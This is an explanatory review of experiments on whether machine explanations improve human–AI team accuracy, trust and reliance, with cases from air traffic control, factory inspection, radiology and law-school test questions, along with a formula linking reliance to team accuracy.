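# Automation that explains itself: how well human–machine teams perform, and how well people think they perform

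## What is compared, and how it is measured

Automation is any machine system, including AI, that recommends, decides or acts in a task a person could do. A person and such a system form a human–automation team when they produce one result together. The person usually makes the final decision. For example, a doctor can disregard a suggested diagnosis, and a loan officer can turn down an applicant the software would accept. Many of these systems also show reasons for their recommendations. Researchers in AI and in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have run experiments on how those reasons affect people's trust, their opinion of the machine's work, and the team's results. These three can change in different directions, so an experiment's findings depend heavily on what it compares and measures.

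Air traffic control supplies a compact case. Two aircraft at the same altitude are closing on each other, and the controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, the minimum given by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. In an experiment by Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden sat at a simulated radar screen while a program detected conflicts of this kind and proposed a new heading for one of the aircraft. In some runs the controller saw only a line for the proposed heading. In others a diagram also marked the headings to avoid, and at the fullest setting a short text gave the reason for the turn, including how far apart the program meant the aircraft to pass. The controller could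 take the turn as given, nudge it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, change its altitude instead or, in the Swedish runs, reject the advice outright. (The experiment also varied how closely the advice matched each controller's own way of solving conflicts, which human-factors researchers call strategic conformance.)

### Four comparisons

Four results determine whether the diagram and the text are worth showing: how well controllers perform without the program, how well the program performs without controllers, how well the two perform together when the program shows only the line (the advice-only condition), and how well they perform together when it also shows the reasons for the line.

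The effect of the explanation is the difference between teams that receive the machine's advice with an explanation and teams that receive the advice alone. Comparing explained teams with unaided people does not isolate this effect, because the advice alone might account for the whole gain. That comparison shows whether people do better with the machine than without it, a result called augmentation. Synergy is a stricter standard, which a team meets only if it outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone.

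These definitions come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which illustrates them with two tasks from one earlier experiment. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the machine was right 73% of the time in each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which counts as augmentation even though the machine alone was more accurate. At classifying bird images, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, higher than either people or the machine alone.

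The right measure depends on the real alternative to the team. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the choice is between an aided and an unaided person, so the relevant measure is augmentation. Elsewhere, Vaccaro and colleagues argue, there is little reason to use a team that performs worse than its better member, since one could use that member alone. Even a team that achieves synergy may perform poorly. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss synergy under its other common name, complementarity, and point out that a poor judge and a poor program can achieve it by being slightly less poor together. Nobody can check for synergy until the right answers are known, and it doesn't account for the time and effort spent to gain the extra accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic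 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a stricter benchmark, the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own judgement with that in the machine's advice.

Few experiments collect all four results. The controllers in the radar study first solved 36 conflicts by hand, but the researchers used those runs to build the advice, not as a baseline. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, gathered 1,955 measured differences between teams and unaided people. The experimenters had also tested the AI alone for only 171 of them.

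Reviewers use Hedges' g to pool experiments that score different things. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, corrected for the upward bias of small samples. *AutoAnalysis* reports a pooled g of 0.53 for augmentation, which means the average team result was about half a standard deviation above the average unaided one. On this common scale, a gain in speed and a gain in accuracy can look the same, though they may matter very differently to the people doing the work.

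### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information, shown with a machine's output, about why the machine gave that output. Human-factors researchers more often speak of transparency, meaning how far a system shows its user its reasoning, aims and limits. The main kinds are these:

- Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that counted most towards the output, often as a heat map over an image.
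- Examples show earlier cases that resemble the present one.
- Counterfactuals show what would have had to differ for the output to change, such as a higher income on a loan application.
- Text rationales give reasons in sentences, written by a person or generated by a language model.
- Reasoning traces are the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer; some products show it in full or in summary.
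- Displays of the machine's aims show what it is trying to do next.

Researchers have not studied all types of explanation equally. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 58 studies that used feature highlights, 14 that used examples and 8 that used counterfactuals, so "explanations" in a medical finding usually means highlights. For counterfactuals, participants in the loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) saw three altered versions of an application, with the changed values highlighted. One of the two programs that Procter and colleagues showed to air traffic controllers displays its aims by circling the aircraft that constrain its plan and drawing its intended paths in magenta.

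Some aids are borderline cases. A probability beside each answer shows how confident the machine is but not why, and experimenters often test it as an alternative to explanations. An explanation also doesn't have to be correct to count as one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, notes that correct advice can come with an incorrect explanation, and incorrect advice can come with one that looks sound.

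### Trust, reliance, perceived quality and performance

Experimenters measure four things that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. The paper places trust in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of that sequence, meaning whether the person follows the machine's output.

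A lot can happen between the two. An operator who trusts the automation may have no time to engage it. Somebody with little faith in a program may follow it anyway, because they have even less faith in themselves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence come into play. (Part of the literature muddies this by calling reliance "behavioural trust" or "demonstrated trust".)

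Lee and See call for calibration, a match between how much a person trusts the automation and what it can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's abilities leads to misuse, as when the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also call for resolution, which means that trust should change when capability changes. A person who trusts a good system and a bad one about equally has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust. Information about the automation's performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for) can keep trust in line with capability. Most explanations supply information about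 process.

Researchers usually measure trust with a rating scale. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed 21 controllers and students solutions to air traffic conflicts. The solutions appeared on their own, with a heat map, or as a storyboard with alternatives. Participants then rated the statement "I felt confident when using the tool" from 1 to 5.

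Reliance seems easier to measure than trust because it leaves a record. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the machine's. Westin and colleagues used a finer scale, from accepting the proposed turn as given to changing it altogether. They also recorded the difference between the separation a controller achieved and the separation the program had proposed. This difference measures reliance, though it could be mistaken for a safety result because it is in nautical miles. A controller who changes the turn to leave more room gets a larger difference, even though the aircraft end up farther apart.

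Agreement is imperfect evidence that the advice influenced someone, because they might have made the same choice without it. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer both before and after giving the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. This design shows who switched, and whether they went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It shows nothing when the person's first answer already matched the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) acknowledges. People may also cling to their first answer, and many real jobs don't involve answering before seeing the advice. For that reason, Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study people who see the advice from the start.

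Perceived quality is people's rating of the machine, its advice or the joint result. The questionnaire by Hurter and colleagues asked whether the tool would increase respondents' accuracy and let them solve conflicts faster. The answers are forecasts by people who had just used an unfamiliar display, not measurements of their performance.

Task performance is the result measured against an outside standard. When a task has a right answer, the standard is usually accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported. Otherwise, experimenters count errors, time the work or check a physical limit, such as the 5-mile minimum between aircraft. A controller who departs from the advice has not necessarily made a mistake, because two different turns can both keep aircraft safely apart. But a hotel review is either fake or genuine, and in tasks like that the link between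 reliance and accuracy is exact.

### From reliance to accuracy

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the person sees the machine's advice before deciding. The final answer can then be right in only two ways: the person accepts correct advice, or the person overrides wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues build their analysis on this fact. Write p for the machine's accuracy, a for the rate at which the person accepts correct advice, and r for the rate at which the person overrides wrong advice. Then

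team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Agreement with the machine is p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r). The term 1 − r is the rate of overreliance, the share of wrong advice that the person follows.

An accuracy figure can leave out a lot. In an invented example, a person alone gets 70% of cases right and a machine alone gets 80%. The experimenter tests the team first with the machine's advice alone, and then with the advice and an explanation.

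| Invented example | Correct advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice overridden (r) | Agreement with machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | – | 70% |
| Machine alone | – | – | – | 80% |
| Team, advice only | 0.85 | 0.45 | 79% | 77% |
| Team, explained advice | 0.90 | 0.25 | 87% | 77% |

The team is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the machine alone, so there is augmentation without synergy. Explanations don't make the team more accurate, although people follow the machine more when they have them. Out of 100 cases, the machine is right in 80. Without explanations, the person accepts 68 of those 80 and catches 9 of the 20 errors. With explanations, the person accepts 72 and catches 5, so the four cases gained are offset by the four lost.

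By the same counts, the team loses to the machine because it overrides correct advice more often than wrong advice. Each override of wrong advice adds a correct answer to the machine's total and each override of correct advice removes one, so a team beats its machine only if more of its overrides are right than wrong. Here the person with bare advice makes 9 good overrides and 12 bad ones (80 + 9 − 12 = 77), and the person with explained advice makes 5 good and 8 bad. The explanations made the person worse at telling good advice from bad. With bare advice, the person accepts 85% of correct advice and 55% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 points. With explanations, the figures are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 points.

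If this person and this machine made their errors independently, they would agree in 62% of cases even if the person never saw the advice. An agreement rate of 79% therefore does not mean that the person relied on the machine in 79% of cases.

Whether an explanation appears useful also depends on the accuracy of the machine used in the experiment. If the acceptance and override rates of the invented example stay the same and only p changes, the explanation raises the team's accuracy from 81% to 83.5% when the machine is right 90% of the time, but lowers it from 69% to 64% when the machine is right 60% of the time. Real people would probably adjust to a worse machine, at least a little. Even so, an experiment that reports accuracy at a single value of p cannot distinguish an explanation that informs people from one that only makes them more likely to accept a good machine's advice.

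Team accuracy also doesn't show how often people followed the machine's recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a machine is right 70% of the time, a team that is also right 70% of the time may have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of the machine's recommendations. Conversely, a person who follows 7 of 10 recommendations from such a machine, 7 of which are correct, can get 10, 8, 6 or 4 answers right, depending on which 7 they follow.

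With more than two options, the formula still works if r counts only the cases in which the person rejects wrong advice and also finds the right answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured both rates this way. In one of their experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with advice from a language model. The questions were chosen so that the model was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the advice accepted 62.5% of the correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones, which gives 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275, or 48.5%, the accuracy the experimenters recorded. Among those who also read the model's text rationale, the rates were 89.2% and 47.5%, and accuracy was 72.5%, higher than the model's own. Acceptance and recovery rose together, unlike in the invented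 example. The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show whether either group did better than people would have done alone.

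## The view that explanations make the team perform better

In the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, acceptance of right answers and recovery from wrong ones rose together. People who expect explanations to improve results hope to see this pattern. Their argument starts from the fact that a machine and its operator usually know different things.

Suppose a planning program recommends sending a boat to search a stretch of coast, and the operator has just read that the commander wants the search to go unnoticed. The recommendation alone doesn't show whether the program took this into account. If the screen also shows that the program picked the boat for its speed, the operator can see that it didn't, and can send something quieter. An explanation can also keep the operator from rejecting good advice. A recommendation to send the slowest vehicle looks like a mistake until the screen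 shows that no other vehicle has a sensor that works in fog. After enough cases of both kinds, the operator knows what the program tends to miss.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, argue that people who can't see what a prediction rests on can't check it against their knowledge of the job, so their expertise goes unused. An explanation lets them make that check, even though it doesn't make the machine more accurate. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations may also help people learn, by directing them to the features of a task that matter and showing how the AI uses them. This should help most when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases.

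### The agent transparency model

Human-factors researchers had already turned this argument into a design guide. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, considered soldiers who supervise robots and other machines that act with some independence, which they call agents. They started from situation awareness, the engineer Mica Endsley's term for a person's knowledge of a changing environment. In her account, a fighter pilot first notices three enemy aircraft, then works out from their positions what they are up to, then predicts whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues asked what an operator would need to know in order to follow an agent in the same way, and sorted the answer into levels:

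- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen next, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might manage with just the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

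Chen and colleagues expect transparency to work by calibrating the operator's trust to the agent's reliability, so that the operator uses the agent when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. They call accepting correct advice "proper use" and replacing wrong advice with a right answer "proper disuse". They want a transparent interface to make the rates of both high. These rates are a and r in the formula for team accuracy.

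They state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less. They expect a fuller display to require more effort, because there is more to read, unless designers combine the information into simple graphics or have the agent do some of the calculation.

### Planning missions for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants played the operator of a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a Plan A, its first choice, and a Plan B. Before choosing, participants monitored the vehicles and read four messages, such as patrol reports and notes from the commander, two of which were relevant to the decision. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three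 levels of transparency. In three of every eight, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. This design recreated the situation that the argument for explanations describes, in which the operator knows something the machine has overlooked.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, describes the displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The next added a text box of reasons and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure of. It used see-through wedges and icons, along with written notes, for example that fog might affect a vehicle's speed in ways the agent couldn't predict.

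| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Implied team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column is calculated by putting the two rates into the formula for team accuracy. An operator who always chose Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so the team did better than the agent even with the plainest display, as expected, since participants had read the messages. Adding reasons raised both rates by more than ten percentage points. Adding information about uncertainty as well barely changed how often participants accepted correct advice, but it raised how often they rejected wrong advice by another 14 points. Participants never planned without the agent, so the experiment can't show how much it helped them overall.

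Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and reported no more workload, though Chen and colleagues had feared increases in both. They also rated the system as easier to use when it gave reasons. They trusted the agent's choice of action more with the fullest display than with the plainest, but their trust in its analysis of information stayed level. The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so the added trust did not reflect better choices. A rise in an average rating can't show whether trust moved closer to the right level or past it.

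According to Bhaskara, the information in the experiment's displays was always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. This made the operator's job easier than it might be elsewhere, because an operator who compared the reasons with the messages could trust the reasons. That would not be safe with a system whose explanations of its own output can be false.

Giving more explanation doesn't reliably bring more benefit. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, also reviewed by Bhaskara, participants led a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave none. When the display also showed how old the fog report was, the improvement disappeared. The extra detail seems to have left participants unsure what to make of the report. Trust was slightly lower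 with the reason alone than with the other displays, even though participants accepted the fewest wrong suggestions in that condition. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning that people may use automation better without trusting it more.

The model depends on fuller displays making operators better informed, but the evidence for this is patchy. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 studies, found nine that measured situation awareness, of which some showed an improvement and others no effect. Bhaskara also points out that the early experiments never tested whether operators understood more accurately how the agent worked. The rates in the table show that people made better decisions, but they don't measure what people understood.

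### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner and colleagues tested people on the kind of work they do for a living, rather than on simulated missions. In June and July 2021, 48 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Everyone saw a reference picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. Some of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect.

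In February and March 2024, the researchers repeated the design online with 113 radiologists in the United States. The radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lung lesions. The score was again the same in both groups, so any difference between the groups came from the heatmap.

The table gives the average results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed. It weights the two shares equally, so the many sound items don't outweigh the few faulty ones.

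| Group | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions overruled | Defects or lesions found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Factory AI alone | – | – | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 90.4% | 83.8% |
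| X-ray AI alone | – | – | 71.4% | 82.2% |

In the factory, workers with the heatmap had a median error rate about a fifth that of workers with only the score. The difference in average error rates was smaller, at 3.7% versus 11.4%. Both groups took about five seconds per board. Workers with only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone, while 73% of those with the heatmap did better than the AI.

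A heatmap could help this much with circuit boards because it showed the worker where to look. By comparing the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board, the worker could quickly see whether a component was missing or the AI had reacted to a speck of dust. This check took little special knowledge. When Senoner and colleagues gave the same task to people recruited online, the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the 7.7-point gain for factory workers.

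The factory result is the experiment's best evidence for the claim that explanations help with both good and bad advice, but it supports the part about good advice more strongly. The AI's published scores imply that it made only five mistakes in the 200 boards: two missed defects and three false alarms. A worker with only the score overruled about 13 correct predictions, and a worker with the heatmap about 3. The heatmap helped the average worker catch only about half a mistake more, because there were so few to catch. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from workers rejecting correct advice less often.

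With the heatmap, the radiologists followed correct predictions more often but overruled wrong ones less often. The second difference was only seven percentage points, and because the AI made just five mistakes, that amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. Still, it is the opposite of what Senoner and colleagues had predicted. The radiologists improved because they raised fewer false alarms, on roughly 23% of the clear X-rays instead of 32%, but they didn't find more lesions. Senoner and colleagues think the detection rate didn't change because radiologists in both groups were cautious, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. It may also matter that a marked region on an X-ray is less conclusive than a marked spot on a circuit board, because the radiologist must still judge whether the shadow there is a lesion.

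Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* reports two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants always knew whether the AI had classified a mould as faulty, and for half of the experiment they also saw highlights that justified the classification. The highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when they marked the real fault, but increased errors when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, where a person who looks only at the highlight can miss it.

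### A warning about one weakness

The factory AI made too few mistakes to show much about catching them, but more recent work gives better evidence. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a changing process with support from an AI. The instructions warned one group where the AI's errors could occur. Another group had the same kind of support without the warning. The warned group performed better, particularly when the AI made a mistake.

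The second experiment used a more demanding task and added a group without support. The supported participants did better than this group, so the experiment showed augmentation as well as a benefit from the explanation. Neither experiment had the AI work alone, so neither tested for synergy. After using the AI, participants who had learned of its weakness trusted it no less than the others did, so disclosing a flaw need not reduce trust.

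Rieger and colleagues gave participants general information about the AI in advance, rather than a heatmap or a list of reasons with each piece of advice. Participants didn't have to work out whether each piece of advice was sound, only recognise the kind of situation in which the AI was likely to fail. This supports the argument that people do better when they learn where a machine is weak. It gives less support to the idea that case-by-case reasons will teach them this, and the approach depends on designers knowing the weakness well enough to describe it.

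*Beyond Predictions*, another 2025 experiment, looked at what an AI could communicate about its own strengths and weaknesses. Participants without help classified 78% of cases correctly, compared with 82.5% for those who received the AI's decisions with its confidence and 81.5% for those who received the decisions with a self-assessment. These gains reflect both the advice and the information about it. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between groups.

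### Accepting more good advice and less bad

Chen and colleagues, like Senoner and colleagues, predict that explanations will lead people to accept correct advice more often and also to reject wrong advice more often. If both happen, the team becomes more accurate regardless of how accurate the machine is. People who think that explanations mainly persuade expect them to increase acceptance of wrong advice as well as correct advice, so the team would gain only if the machine is right most of the time. Others, who want automation to work the way its operator does, expect the benefit to come from the familiarity of the solution, whether or not the machine explains it.

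Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the first two possibilities. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice, from bias, which is how ready the person is to agree with advice whether it is correct or wrong. An explanation that informs should raise sensitivity, while one that only persuades should shift bias.

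*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured both, in a vehicle-planning task like the one Mercado and colleagues used. Each of 131 students chose between two vehicles on 200 missions, with a recommender that was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display showed little more than the weight given to each requirement, such as fuel or travel time. For the other half, it also showed how the recommender scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. When the advice was wrong, the screen contained evidence of the error. For example, the map might show rain across a vehicle's path that was missing from the recommender's calculation. To stop students from rejecting advice as soon as they found any mistake, the experimenters also put harmless mistakes into some of the correct recommendations.

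With the fuller display, the students accepted more correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. Their sensitivity rose, which the persuasion account alone would not predict. But they rejected no more of the wrong advice than before, even with the evidence in front of them, and their bias towards agreeing grew. The paper cites two earlier experiments in which the gains also came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In a third experiment it cites, a fuller display led people to reject wrong advice less often and made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

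In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a 2023 experiment, participants knew before each block of missions how reliable the recommender would be. A fuller display did help them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. The researchers suspected that people had not examined the display closely when they expected the advice to be right. The agent in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues was wrong on three missions in eight, perhaps often enough to make its reasons worth checking.

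## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

Some researchers think that explanations work mainly by reassuring people, which makes them more likely to agree with the machine whether or not it is right. On this view, explanations raise a and lower r in the formula for team accuracy. A person may be reassured that the machine has reasons without ever examining them. Checking a reason takes effort, and often knowledge that the person doesn't have, but a person can take a fluent reason as a sign of competence without either.

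The idea is older than today's AI. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, which corrected undue distrust of reliable aids but also led students to trust unreliable ones too much.

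This seems to conflict with Rieger and colleagues' finding that a warning about an AI's weakness made people better at supervising it. But their participants learned where to watch for errors, whereas being told why an aid might err can make its past mistakes seem forgivable without helping people spot new ones.

### Reasons added to a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which reports the best-known AI experiment on the question, first reviews earlier studies in which explanations had improved team accuracy. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team with explanations 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their scores, whether or not it informs them.

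Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks and test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the law-school questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants found out after every item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they could earn the largest bonuses only by beating the AI.

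One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both of those and an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. Some groups also saw highlights for the opposite answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. For the law-school questions, the explanation was a one- or two-sentence argument adapted from a test-preparation book. The book didn't defend wrong options, so the researchers wrote an argument for each of them in the same tone.

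The AI helped on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main experiment, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than the AI's own 84%. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved scores on any task compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

Explanations changed people's decisions even though the averages barely differed. People who saw the AI's reasons for its answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but worse on the beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, as in the invented example used to introduce the formula.

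Participants' own accounts suggest why. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' answers about how they had used the AI. In this sample, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim reviews faster, but a reader who skims to the highlighted praise at the start can miss the complaint at the end.

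The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting the case for the AI's answer improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on this task were on reviews that most people judged correctly on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who saw the AI fail on easy cases learned to discount it, which would mean that explanations persuade least when users can spot the error themselves. In the book group, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering law-school questions.

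Showing people both sides when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often in those cases. The team didn't become more accurate, because that also required people to disagree when the AI was wrong, and they had no such prompt to doubt its confident mistakes.

The law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues is evidence against this view, because a language model's rationales raised both people's acceptance of its right answers and their recovery from its wrong ones. Explanations by experts had a smaller effect of the same kind. People who read the experts' explanations accepted 68.3% of right answers and recovered from 36.2% of wrong ones, about six and nine points more than people who saw only the model's answer. Their accuracy was seven points higher, at 55.5%.

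Cohen and colleagues had 80 participants for four conditions, far fewer than Bansal and colleagues, so their estimates are rougher. The explanations may also have differed. Bansal and colleagues took care to defend the wrong options as well as the right ones, whereas a language model that reaches a wrong answer by itself may leave a flaw in its argument that the reader can find. If so, whether an explanation informs or persuades depends partly on whether the reasons given for bad advice are visibly worse.

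### When more agreement is a gain

People who favour explanations can accept much of this and still recommend them. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice by x percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by y points. In a task with two possible answers, the formula for team accuracy gives

change in team accuracy = p × x − (1 − p) × y

If the explanation only persuades, x and y are about equal, and the team becomes more accurate whenever the machine is right more than half the time. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, a rise of 10 points in both rates adds 8 points to the team's accuracy and takes away 2. Many people who work with good machines override them too often, as the factory workers without a heatmap did in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues.

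A recent experiment fits this reply. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that text explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people overrode wrong advice and got the answer right fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Even if the drop is real, at these rates explanations would improve accuracy overall with any machine that is right more than about a third of the time. But the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people could tell good advice from bad. They agreed with the machine more often, and that happened to make their answers more accurate.

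In practice, agreeing more often with an accurate AI may not improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's predictions alone or with explanations that a language model had written to be more or less persuasive. The AI was fairly accurate, so extra reliance should have helped. The explanations increased reliance, but participants' accuracy didn't improve. Participants who saw the prediction alone relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose by as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes by more. Equal rises should still have produced some gain with an accurate AI, so either the harm from wrong predictions was larger than equal rises would cause, or the gain was too small to detect. The persuasive explanations also made people slower.

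An explanation that only persuades can bring a weak user up to the machine's level of accuracy but no further, because someone who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the machine. Bansal and colleagues also worry that where the law or ethics requires a person such as a doctor to decide, an explanation that merely reassures that person weakens the check they were there to provide, although the decision still looks like their own.

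### Empty and invented reasons

If people respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content, a reason with no content should work too. The social psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested this on people about to use a library copier. A researcher asked to go first. When the request was for only five pages, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if the researcher added only that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copier.

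*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) recounts that study and adapts it to software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain the recommendation was. The other ten saw explanations with almost no information, such as that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it.

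Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Eight people in each of the two groups given explanations thought the scope and content of the explanations were just right.

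This result is only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all of them German and with a background in IT. Choosing the salad wasn't an error either, since the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would do much worse. The empty explanation also had some content, because it promised the best result, and some participants mentioned that promise when they gave their reasons. Still, Eiband and colleagues usefully recommend that experimenters compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, since otherwise they can't tell whether the content made a difference.

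Invented reasons had less success in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). Eighty people guessed whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which the researchers had made right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a line of the lyrics that the researchers picked at random. Some of the reasons praised the singer's delivery, and no participant remarked on this, although they knew that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics.

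The invented reasons didn't change what people did. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only about 8% of the time on average. Ten of the 40 people given no reasons switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 given reasons. The group given reasons was also more doubtful that the AI could pick the next winner. Yet its median score on a trust questionnaire, which ran from −2 to 2, was higher, at −0.22 compared with −0.55. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

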